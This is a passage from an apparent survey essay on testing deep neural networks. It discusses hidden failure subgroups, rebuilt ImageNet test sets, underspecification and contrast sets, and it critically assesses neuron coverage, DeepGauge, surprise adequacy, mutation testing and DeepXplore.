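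About a fifth of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed no drain, so these weren't corner cases in the sense of rare inputs, but nobody had labelled them as a group.

The same study gives mixed evidence on whether models are less reliable where they have little training data, a premise the survey's argument needs but leaves out. A hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. It detected 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which were less than half as common as cervical ones, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on only 29 cases.

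In another experiment, a network learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs. It did very well on images with metal hardware (AUC 0.98), which made up 11% of the abnormal group, and much worse on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76), which made up 43%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite subtle visual signs and unreliable labels as reasons for the weaker result. Rarity seems to be only one of several causes of weak performance, and it may matter little when the rare feature is as easy to see as a metal plate.

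Labelling every possible group is impractical, so the team also tried to find groups automatically. They clustered the test images by the network's internal representation and compared the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have noticed the pattern. On the limb X-rays, the clusters didn't separate the known groups.

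More recent work on medical images still treats hidden groups as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail don't always match the information developers have about each image. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, mammography networks were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race had a significant association with missed abnormalities, so a tester who checked only those two factors would have overlooked the more important one.

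### Rebuilding a test set

Average accuracy also depends on where and how the test data were collected, and small changes in collection can affect it a good deal. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same image sources as the original researchers and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new ImageNet images. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could explain only about one point of this.

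One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test images. In that case, one would expect the newest and most accurate models to lose the most. Instead, the ImageNet results closely followed

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

so the more accurate models lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small pixel changes fell almost exactly on the line for the other CIFAR-10 networks. Resistance to small changes, at least of this kind, didn't help with new images.

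Much of the drop depended on how the team chose the images. Online workers selected the candidate images that showed each category. The team used each image's selection rate, the share of workers who selected it, to make several ImageNet test sets from the same pool, and removed any incorrect labels they found. When they matched the selection rates of the original images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they required a selection rate of at least 70%, it fell by 3.2 points, and when they took the ten most frequently selected images in each category, it rose by 2.1 points.

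Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching was flawed. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the selection rates were very noisy. Some new pictures had reached the required rate by luck and were less clear than the originals they were supposed to match. After the researchers took new measurements and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop remained unexplained.

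Labels account for part of the gap too. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard score accepts only one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) compared 315 networks on the old and new ImageNet images and found gaps of roughly 6 to 14 points. The gaps shrank to between 0 and 11 points when any valid label counted as correct, and to between 0 and 6 points under a measure that takes all valid labels into account.

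The rebuilt test sets are therefore weaker evidence that the models are unreliable than the original drop suggests. They still show that an accuracy of 83% depends on how the pictures were chosen as well as on the model. Held-out scores ranked these models well but were poor predictors of how many errors they would make on new pictures.

Some gap remains in more recent tests. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% on the rebuilt ImageNet set, compared with a reported 79% on the original images. The study also shows that some apparent failures are labeling errors. The models were right 23% of the time on images from the rebuilt set that a screening procedure had flagged as hard, and 45% of the time on the flagged images whose labels were confirmed as correct.

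Language models raise a more basic problem, because their training data may include the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that scores on modified versions of 89 programming tasks were 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower than scores on the originals. The modified versions might be harder, but the paper also reports that some models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. A score on such questions no longer estimates performance on new ones, so Recht's reassuring result about image models doesn't apply to language models.

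### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can also have the same held-out score and behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights.

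Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Held-out data from the same early weeks can't show which forecast is right.

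To test for the same effect in real networks, D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images, so the effect depends on the type of change. Accuracy on the standard images was a poor predictor of which copies would do well on the altered ones.

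A larger, more accurate network had the same problem. Across thirty copies of it, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points on the standard images but 1.9 points when the team strongly altered the contrast.

The medical evidence is more mixed. The performance of ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but this difference didn't seem to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). A similar experiment with a network for skin conditions was less convincing. Of the four skin types with a reported test result, only one showed variation that was hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests isn't very surprising.

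A gap in the training data can't explain these differences by itself, because every copy had the same gap. The results of a stress test therefore apply only to the trained copy that was tested, so developers who retrain a model need to run the test again, even if the data and the held-out score haven't changed.

Evidence from newer models is less direct. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three different seeds and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The seed apparently made little difference to most of the grammatical abilities tested. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02, although it was at least 0.16 in a tenth of the conditions.

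In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), two models from the Qwen3 family scored 94.5% and 95.0% on mathematical tasks. After the researchers thoroughly shuffled the material, the models scored 56.0% and 70.0%. A developer who chose between them by their scores on the unshuffled material would have missed this 14-point difference. The models differ in size, so this isn't underspecification in D'Amour's sense.

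### Small edits that change the answer

Some gaps appear in both the training and test data because of how people wrote or selected the examples. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where one does. A model can therefore treat these words as a sign that the sentence doesn't follow, and this shortcut will work on the held-out examples too.

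One solution is to edit test examples by hand. An expert makes a small change that usually alters the right answer, such as replacing "two dogs" with "three dogs" in a true description of a photograph. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. Contrast sets can detect excessive invariance, where a model gives the same answer even though the right answer has changed. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers the original and all the edited versions correctly.

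Researchers made contrast sets for ten language datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. The table gives percentage scores for five of them, though the scoring method differs between datasets.

| Dataset and task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, opinions in film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
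| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row tests whether the program can tell what a sentence's final phrase belongs to. In "she ate pasta with a fork", the phrase belongs to the eating, while in "she ate pasta with cheese" it belongs to the pasta. If the program's successes on the original and edited sentences were independent, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which suggests that it often gave both sentences the same structure and so got one wrong. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the program could hardly ever change its answer in response to the final phrase.

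To check whether the edits had simply made the examples harder, the researchers tested people on four of the datasets. Human scores barely changed on the film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%). On Quoref, a set of reading questions, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty explains some of the model's drop but probably not all of it. Gardner and colleagues add that a contrast set can only reveal faults. A model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody tried.

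The models in these experiments are now old. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made symbolic edits to logic questions and found that most newer models' accuracy hardly changed, even though many of their individual answers did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was very stable on one set of logic puzzles but still changed some of its answers on AR-LSAT, a harder set. The problem seems to be smaller in newer models on easier tasks, but it remains on difficult ones.

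### Collecting data or generating it

Testers can look for missed failures by collecting more real data or by generating new inputs. Collected inputs are certainly realistic, and a random sample of them gives an unbiased failure rate. Sometimes testers don't need new inputs. For example, the chest X-rays without drains were already in the test set, and only the group labels were missing.

Collecting examples is enough when testers can name a group and easily find its members. If a hospital buys a new type of retinal camera, it can take a few hundred photographs and have doctors label them. If the system makes no errors on 300 of them, the rule of three would put its error rate for that camera below about 1%. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark such groups in the test data, for example by scanner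 or patient background, and to evaluate each separately. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, also asks for confidence intervals for each group, which would show when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

Testers who can't search for the group directly have to collect many random examples to find it. If one digit in 10,000 is a barred seven, they need about 30,000 random digits for a 95% chance of finding one, and about three million to find 300. Collecting more data the same way also doesn't remove bias in the collection method. Gardner and colleagues make this point about rebuilt test sets, which repeat the original procedure and so probably miss the same cases.

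Generating test data makes more sense in these cases, and when the real situation is too dangerous to stage, such as a trailer blocking the road in front of a fast-moving car. It also lets a tester make controlled comparisons by changing one feature and keeping the rest of the input fixed. Adversarial examples are another reason to generate data, since they almost never appear in collected photographs.

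However, generated inputs aren't a random sample of the inputs a model will receive in use, so testers can't calculate its real failure rate from them. Suppose a driving network fails on 30 of 100 generated foggy scenes. Its failure rate in real fog could be much higher or lower than 30%, depending on how realistic the generated fog is and which roads the tester started with.

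## Does reaching a network's unusual internal states reveal faults?

Testers who generate inputs must decide which ones to make and when to stop. For hand-written programs, engineers often base these decisions on code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. If no test executes a statement, the tests can't find an error in it. Some standards therefore require high coverage. Ma and colleagues cite one for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two critical levels.

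Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because nearly every image runs through the same lines of code. Images differ in the values they produce inside the network, so researchers have proposed counting how many neurons, or ranges of neuron values, a set of tests reaches. They hope that tests that reach more of these internal states also find more faults.

### Neuron coverage

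Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure, neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a set of tests T and a network whose neurons form the set N,

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, rescaled so that each layer's outputs run from 0 to 1. If four of a network's six neurons have outputs above 0 and only one has an output above 0.75, neuron coverage is 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

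The threshold matters just as much in large networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage on ResNet56, a network for CIFAR-10, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Unaltered images covered 95.1% of its neurons at a threshold of 0, 26.9% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75. Depending on the threshold, a tester could report almost complete coverage or almost none for the same images.

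Even complete neuron coverage may not mean that a network is well tested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) calls the measure coarse and reports finding corner-case behaviour even after coverage reached 100%. This isn't surprising, because a neuron counts as covered once a single image activates it, even though it might behave differently on others.

One response, proposed in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is to use coverage criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers rather than only for single activations. One criterion, sign-sign coverage, requires tests to show that a change in the sign of one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. According to Ma and colleagues, tests generated with these criteria found more defects than random tests did, but only on networks with at most five hidden layers and 400 neurons.

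### DeepGauge's ranges

Ma and colleagues object to neuron coverage because it uses the same threshold for every neuron. Some neurons' outputs vary a lot and others' barely change, so a threshold that suits one neuron may be too high for another to reach. The researchers also found that neuron coverage was almost the same for ordinary test images as for sets that included adversarial ones.

DeepGauge instead gives each neuron n its own scale, from its lowest output on the training data, lowₙ, to its highest, highₙ. This range is the neuron's major function region. The values below lowₙ and above highₙ, the out-of-range regions described earlier, form its corner-case region.

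The first criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

The other two criteria concern the out-of-range regions. Let U be the number of neurons that at least one test pushes above highₙ, and L the number that at least one test pushes below lowₙ. Neuron boundary coverage counts both, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions:

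NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 · |N|)

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

For example, suppose a neuron's outputs on the training data run from 0.1 to 2.4, and the tester divides this range into four equal sections. Each section is 0.575 wide, so the first ends at 0.675 and the second at 1.25. Four tests produce outputs of 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.6. The first output falls in section one, the next two fall in section two, and the last exceeds the training maximum. The tests reached two of the four sections and one of the two out-of-range regions, so k-multisection and boundary coverage are both 50% for this neuron. Strong activation coverage is 100% because the tests reached the neuron's only region above the training maximum.

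Full boundary coverage can be impossible. If a ReLU neuron's minimum output in training is zero, no input can push it lower. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU is one reason tests usually reached a larger share of the regions above the training range than of the regions above and below it combined.

### What DeepGauge found

Ma and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 ImageNet test images. For each of several attacks, they made an adversarial version of every image and added that set to the originals. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which takes many small gradient sign steps while keeping the result close to the original image. The table gives neuron boundary coverage.

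| Network | Test images alone | With fast gradient sign images | With basic iterative images | With Carlini–Wagner images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% |

The original images reached far more of the ordinary range. With 1,000 sections per neuron, their k-multisection coverage was 32.2% on VGG-19 and 43.0% on ResNet-50. Ma and colleagues conclude that existing test data are skewed towards the major function region. Their finding is the most direct evidence for the claim that common datasets do little to test corner-case behaviour.

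The size of the difference depends partly on how finely one divides the range. With 10,000 sections instead of 1,000, coverage on ResNet-50 fell from 43.0% to 22.8%. Each image gives a neuron only one value, so the 5,000 images could cover at most 50% of the 10,000 sections.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that tests with higher coverage may be more likely to find defects, because adversarial images both reveal errors and raise coverage. But even if errors often come with new internal states, searching for new states may not be a good way to find errors. The Carlini–Wagner results also count against the conclusion. Ma and colleagues describe this attack as arguably the most effective of the four they studied, yet it added only 0.1 points of boundary coverage on VGG-19, consistent with its small effect on the digit network mentioned earlier.

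### How much of the measure is dataset size?

By definition, no training image lies outside the training range. A test set from the same source should therefore rarely do so either, and a simple calculation shows how rarely. (Ma and colleagues don't make this calculation.)

Take n training images and m test images, all drawn at random from one source, and consider a single neuron. If there are no ties, each of the m + n images is equally likely to produce the neuron's highest output. The tests reach its upper region exactly when one of the test images produces that highest output, so the probability is

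m / (m + n)

In expectation, the tests reach the same fraction of all the neurons' upper regions. This holds even if the neurons' outputs are correlated, although correlation makes the result for any one network less predictable.

MNIST has 10,000 test images and 60,000 training images, which gives 14.3%. Using 5,000 ImageNet test images and about 1.4 million training images gives about 0.4%. The next table compares these values with the strong neuron activation coverage that Ma and colleagues measured. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are their three networks for recognizing digits.

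| Network | Neurons | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 14.3% | 38.5% |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 94,059 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The sizes of the two datasets are enough to explain the measured coverage for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. In LeNet-1, the tests reached the upper region of 20 neurons, while the calculation gives about seven. A few unusual images may have pushed many neurons out of range together, which would have a large effect on coverage in such a small network.

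The ImageNet results are more than ten times the calculated value, so something else must contribute to them. The test photographs may differ slightly from the training photographs. A network may also respond differently to the images it was trained on, which would violate the assumption that all images are equally likely to produce the highest output. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

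Still, the calculation makes the measure hard to interpret. A tester can raise coverage by adding more ordinary images. On MNIST, 10,000 ordinary test digits should reach about 14% of the upper regions, and 60,000 should reach about half. Collecting more training data will lower coverage even if the tests stay the same.

In a large network, an out-of-range value is also a doubtful sign that an image is unusual. ResNet-50 has 188,118 out-of-range regions, two for each neuron, and 5,000 ordinary test photographs reached 4.1% of them, or about 7,700. That is an average of more than 1.5 regions per photograph. Unless a few strange photographs reached most of these regions, many ordinary ones must count as corner cases by DeepGauge's definition.

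DeepGauge's figures therefore support the survey's premise only weakly. Common test sets stay mostly within the training ranges, but so would any test set produced by a random split, even if the network handled rare inputs perfectly.

### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

An early critique, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), explains why adversarial images can make coverage look useful. When a criterion divides a network's internal states into many small cells, adversarial examples are spread throughout them, while natural images are very sparse. A search for errors therefore enters new cells as a side effect. The paper's preliminary experiments suggest that earlier studies found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little.

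Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a correlation between coverage and robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack to produce the other 75. One of their robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image must be altered before the network can label it differently. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

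Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10 had the only positive correlation with a robustness measure, and it was also weak.

In this part of the study, Dong and colleagues ran the same test set on different networks, so the result means that networks in which ordinary images activate more neurons are slightly less robust. This doesn't quite address the question of a tester, who has one network and wants to know which of several test sets is better.

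In their second comparison, which is closer to practice, they tested whether retraining with added adversarial images made networks more robust when those images had raised coverage more. They found no such relationship for any criterion, and the only significant correlation was negative.

Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests, making 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks that recognised digits, classified CIFAR-10 photographs or steered a car. They altered the images with one of two attacks, adding a term to the attack's objective that favours evenly spread neuron activity. Increasing this term's weight generally raised neuron coverage. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network.

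Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (above 0.7), and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural and often pushed the network's answers towards a few labels.

The design probably makes coverage look somewhat worse than it is. The extra term and the attack must share the same small change to each image, so giving the term more weight makes it harder to cause an error. On average, 65% of the images fooled the network when the weight was zero and 35% when it was largest. Any added term would probably have caused some decline.

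Some results were also more favorable to coverage. For ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, which is below the threshold for a strong correlation but doesn't suggest that coverage does harm. A success rate also doesn't distinguish between errors with different causes. A suite of 100 images that all fail for the same reason would score 100%, although a developer would learn more from ten failures with different causes.

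Still, the experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as the target of a search for adversarial errors. Other work supports this conclusion. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation with methods that follow the gradient. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated their study and found that the gradient methods uncovered more failures. This makes sense because following the gradient raises the error directly, while changing an input to activate a new neuron may have no bearing on the label. The 2022 paper also reports that adversarial training with gradient methods couldn't repair the failures coverage-guided methods uncovered, so the two approaches seem to find partly different faults.

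These studies mostly define a fault as an adversarial example. Coverage might be better at finding other kinds of fault, but there is little evidence for that either. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several criteria and found that many weren't sensitive to a test set's functional diversity or its ability to detect defects.

Coverage can also fail to reveal that rare inputs are missing from a test set. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set might reach high coverage simply because it shares the training set's biases. Suppose a digit network has never seen a barred seven and has no neuron that responds to the bar. A test set without barred sevens could still activate every neuron, giving 100% coverage. Similarly, tests of a hand-written program can execute every statement without revealing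 that the programmer forgot to write a rule for some situation.

### The replies from defenders of coverage

Some critics of coverage don't consider it useless. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against making it the objective when generating tests. They note that researchers have similar doubts about code coverage, which is still widely used even though it may not correlate with defect detection either.

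A more substantial reply is that coverage is meant to measure how much the tests exercise, not how many faults they find. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a large suite that triggers none. On this view, a test set made entirely of adversarial images could deserve a low score, and a good set should combine ordinary, near-boundary, rare and adversarial inputs.

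This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Code coverage is informative even when all tests pass, because each statement is a definite part of the program that might contain a mistake. It's much less clear that a neuron value between 0.675 and 1.25 is a distinct piece of behaviour that needs its own test. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still introduces neural coverage by analogy with code coverage, noting that tests that execute more code are more likely to find problems in it.

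Other defenders accept that the early criteria were poor and try to design better ones. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which uses no thresholds or sections. It measures how widely each neuron's outputs spread and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the tests. When i = j, it is simply the variance of one neuron. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan's experiments, NLC did better than the older criteria.

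Kim and colleagues show that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests with values of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, every test raises the score and the final variance is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the method ignores the other two and the variance stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

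NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't tell how much remains to be covered, and Kim and colleagues found that one layer can dominate the total. They also dispute part of the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues judged criteria partly by whether adversarial test sets scored higher than ordinary ones, which again assumes that coverage should track the number of errors. However, Kim and colleagues considered a separate experiment, in which NLC guided the alteration of inputs, properly designed. NLC might therefore still be useful for guiding a search, even if testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

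It is still unclear whether reaching a network's unusual internal states reveals faults. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They say the approach assumes that broader coverage makes errors more likely to surface, and they list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as one of the field's open challenges.

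### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy compares each test with the training data as a whole instead of checking neurons one at a time. The tester records the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, such as one layer, in a list called an activation trace. A test is surprising if its trace is unlike those of the training images.

Dong and colleagues describe two versions. One estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new trace, and a low density means high surprise. The other uses distances. Suppose the network labels image x as a 7. Let a be the training image of a 7 whose trace is closest to that of x, and let b be the training image of any other digit whose trace is closest to that of a. The distance-based surprise is

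DSA(x) = d(x, a) / d(a, b)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between traces. If x lies 3 units from a, and a lies 6 units from b, the surprise is 0.5. If x lies 9 units from a, it is 1.5, so x is further from the nearest known 7 than that 7 is from another digit.

This is closer to the idea of a rare input than DeepGauge's regions. An image can be surprising because of an unusual combination of values that are each within range, and a single neuron slightly above its training maximum hardly affects the score. Every image also gets a score, which can help the tester decide which unlabelled images are worth sending to a person.

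A network may classify a surprising image correctly and misclassify an unsurprising one. For example, it may classify a barred seven correctly even though the image's trace is unusual, while an ordinary 5 that it confidently classifies as a 6 may have a trace very similar to those of real sixes. The surprise score also depends on the network's representation. If that representation doesn't capture the bar, a barred seven produces nearly the same trace as any other 7 and won't score as surprising.

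In Dong's experiments, surprise adequacy did no better than the other criteria. The density version was negatively correlated with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, and neither version predicted which networks would gain robustness from retraining. Both were positively correlated with neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, so they seem to provide some of the same information. These comparisons used whole test sets, so they provide little evidence of how well the score ranks individual images.

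### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures directly whether tests can detect faults, by introducing faults on purpose. For a hand-written program, an engineer might replace a "less than" with a "greater than" and run the tests again. If at least one test that passed before now fails, the tests have detected the altered program, which testers call a mutant. The mutation score is

(mutants detected) / (mutants made)

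A test set that detects 15 of 20 mutants scores 75%, and the tester can learn from the other five which kinds of change the set misses.

DeepMutation, a method Ma and colleagues describe for neural networks, introduces faults either before or after training. A tester can change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabeling some of the sevens, and then train a new network. Alternatively, the tester can alter a trained network, for example by changing some of its weights.

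The first kind of mutant is harder to judge. D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 copies of ResNet-50 that networks trained with different random seeds can behave differently even without an introduced fault. If a mutant misreads a test image that the original read correctly, the cause may be the wrong labels or just the new seed. The tester therefore has to train several copies with the fault and several without, then check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, which can take a lot of computation. The second kind involves no retraining, so any new error comes from the altered weights.

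Mutation testing can also change how we judge a set of tests. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that slightly altered images should earn a low coverage score if the network still classifies them as before. Kim and colleagues disagree, because such alterations can move an image closer to the decision boundary, where a network's answers may change when developers train it further on new data. They support this argument using mutants as stand-ins for real faults. Inputs near the boundary are well suited to detecting mutants because a small change to the weights is more likely to change their predicted label.

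The usefulness of a high mutation score depends on the faults the tester introduces, and artificial changes to weights may not resemble the faults that training produces. The score also measures whether the tests can distinguish the original network from altered versions of it, so it can be high even when the tests miss faults in the original. For example, if a digit network misreads every barred seven, a test set with no barred sevens could still detect all 20 mutants.

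## How are new tests made by altering existing inputs?

Testers use coverage, surprise and mutation scores to evaluate existing tests. They most often create new tests by altering a seed image from the test set. The seed has a label, or at least an answer on which several models agree, so testers can compare that with the answer a model gives for the altered image.

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the change to an input. DeepXplore follows a gradient, while DeepTest applies ready-made effects such as fog. Fuzzers try random changes and build on the promising ones, and concolic testing calculates a change by solving a set of constraints.

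### DeepXplore's search for disagreements

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same task. It starts from a seed that all of them put in the same category c, then changes the seed until one network disagrees with the rest:

1. Pick one network, j, at random. The search will try to change this network's answer.
2. Pick a neuron, n, that no test has activated so far.
3. Calculate how the objective below changes with each pixel.
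4. Adjust this gradient to fit the tester's constraints and move the image a small step in that direction.
5. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the image, record which neurons it activated and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 2.

The search tries to maximise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to category c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks confident in the original answer, the second lowers network j's confidence in it, and the third activates the unused neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The fast gradient sign method also follows a gradient, but it only tries to make a single network wrong.

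Without constraints, the search could change every pixel separately and produce an image no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed three kinds of change to images. The search could brighten or darken all pixels by the same amount, cover part of the picture with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

In this invented trace, three digit-recognition networks, A, B and C, all classify the seed image as a 7. The search picks C, can change only the image's brightness, and uses weights of λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1.

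| Image | A's confidence in 7 | B's confidence in 7 | C's confidence in 7 | Neuron's output | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.98 |
| One step darker | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 1.17 |
| Two steps darker | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 1.45 |

After the second step, C's confidence in the answer 1 is 0.45, so its answer now differs from A's and B's. DeepXplore saves the image and moves on. A similar search produced the darkened road on which a driving network turned right instead of left.

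### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, and used 2,000 random seeds in each run.

| Task | Permitted change | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | Uniform brightness | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Uniform brightness | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | Uniform brightness | 1,720 to 1,930 |
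| Detecting malicious PDF files | Limits on each feature of the file | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Adding entries to the app's manifest | 2,000 for each |

The tool took about a second on average to find a failure on a laptop. It moves on from each seed image after finding one disagreement, so nearly every ImageNet photograph must have produced one. However, the brightness rule restricts only the kind of change, not its size, except by keeping pixel values between 0 and 255. Some photographs may have become so dark or bright that a person would also hesitate over them, and the counts don't separate these from photographs that remained easy to recognise.

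The Android result is easier to interpret because the changes left a malicious app malicious. The search could only add entries to the app's manifest, a file that declares, among other things, which permissions the app wants. It couldn't remove entries or change the app's code. In one case, it added entries that included permission to make phone calls, and a classifier then labelled the malware as harmless.

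The brightness rule also makes the gradient less important. Because all pixels must change by the same amount, the search can only make the image brighter or darker, and it uses the average of the gradient to decide which. A tester could probably find many of the same images by trying a hundred brightness levels, without looking inside the networks. The gradient matters more when the search has many possible changes to choose from, as with the 545,333 features in the Android dataset.

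Pei and colleagues tested what the coverage term adds by running the search on 2,000 digits with λ₂ = 0 and again with λ₂ = 1. They repeated the comparison twice.

| Run | Disagreements without the coverage term | Disagreements with it | "Diversity" without it | "Diversity" with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

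The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and raised diversity by 7% to 30%. Neuron coverage rose by only a little over one percentage point. Pei and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a tester can inflate the number of disagreements with tiny variations of one failure.

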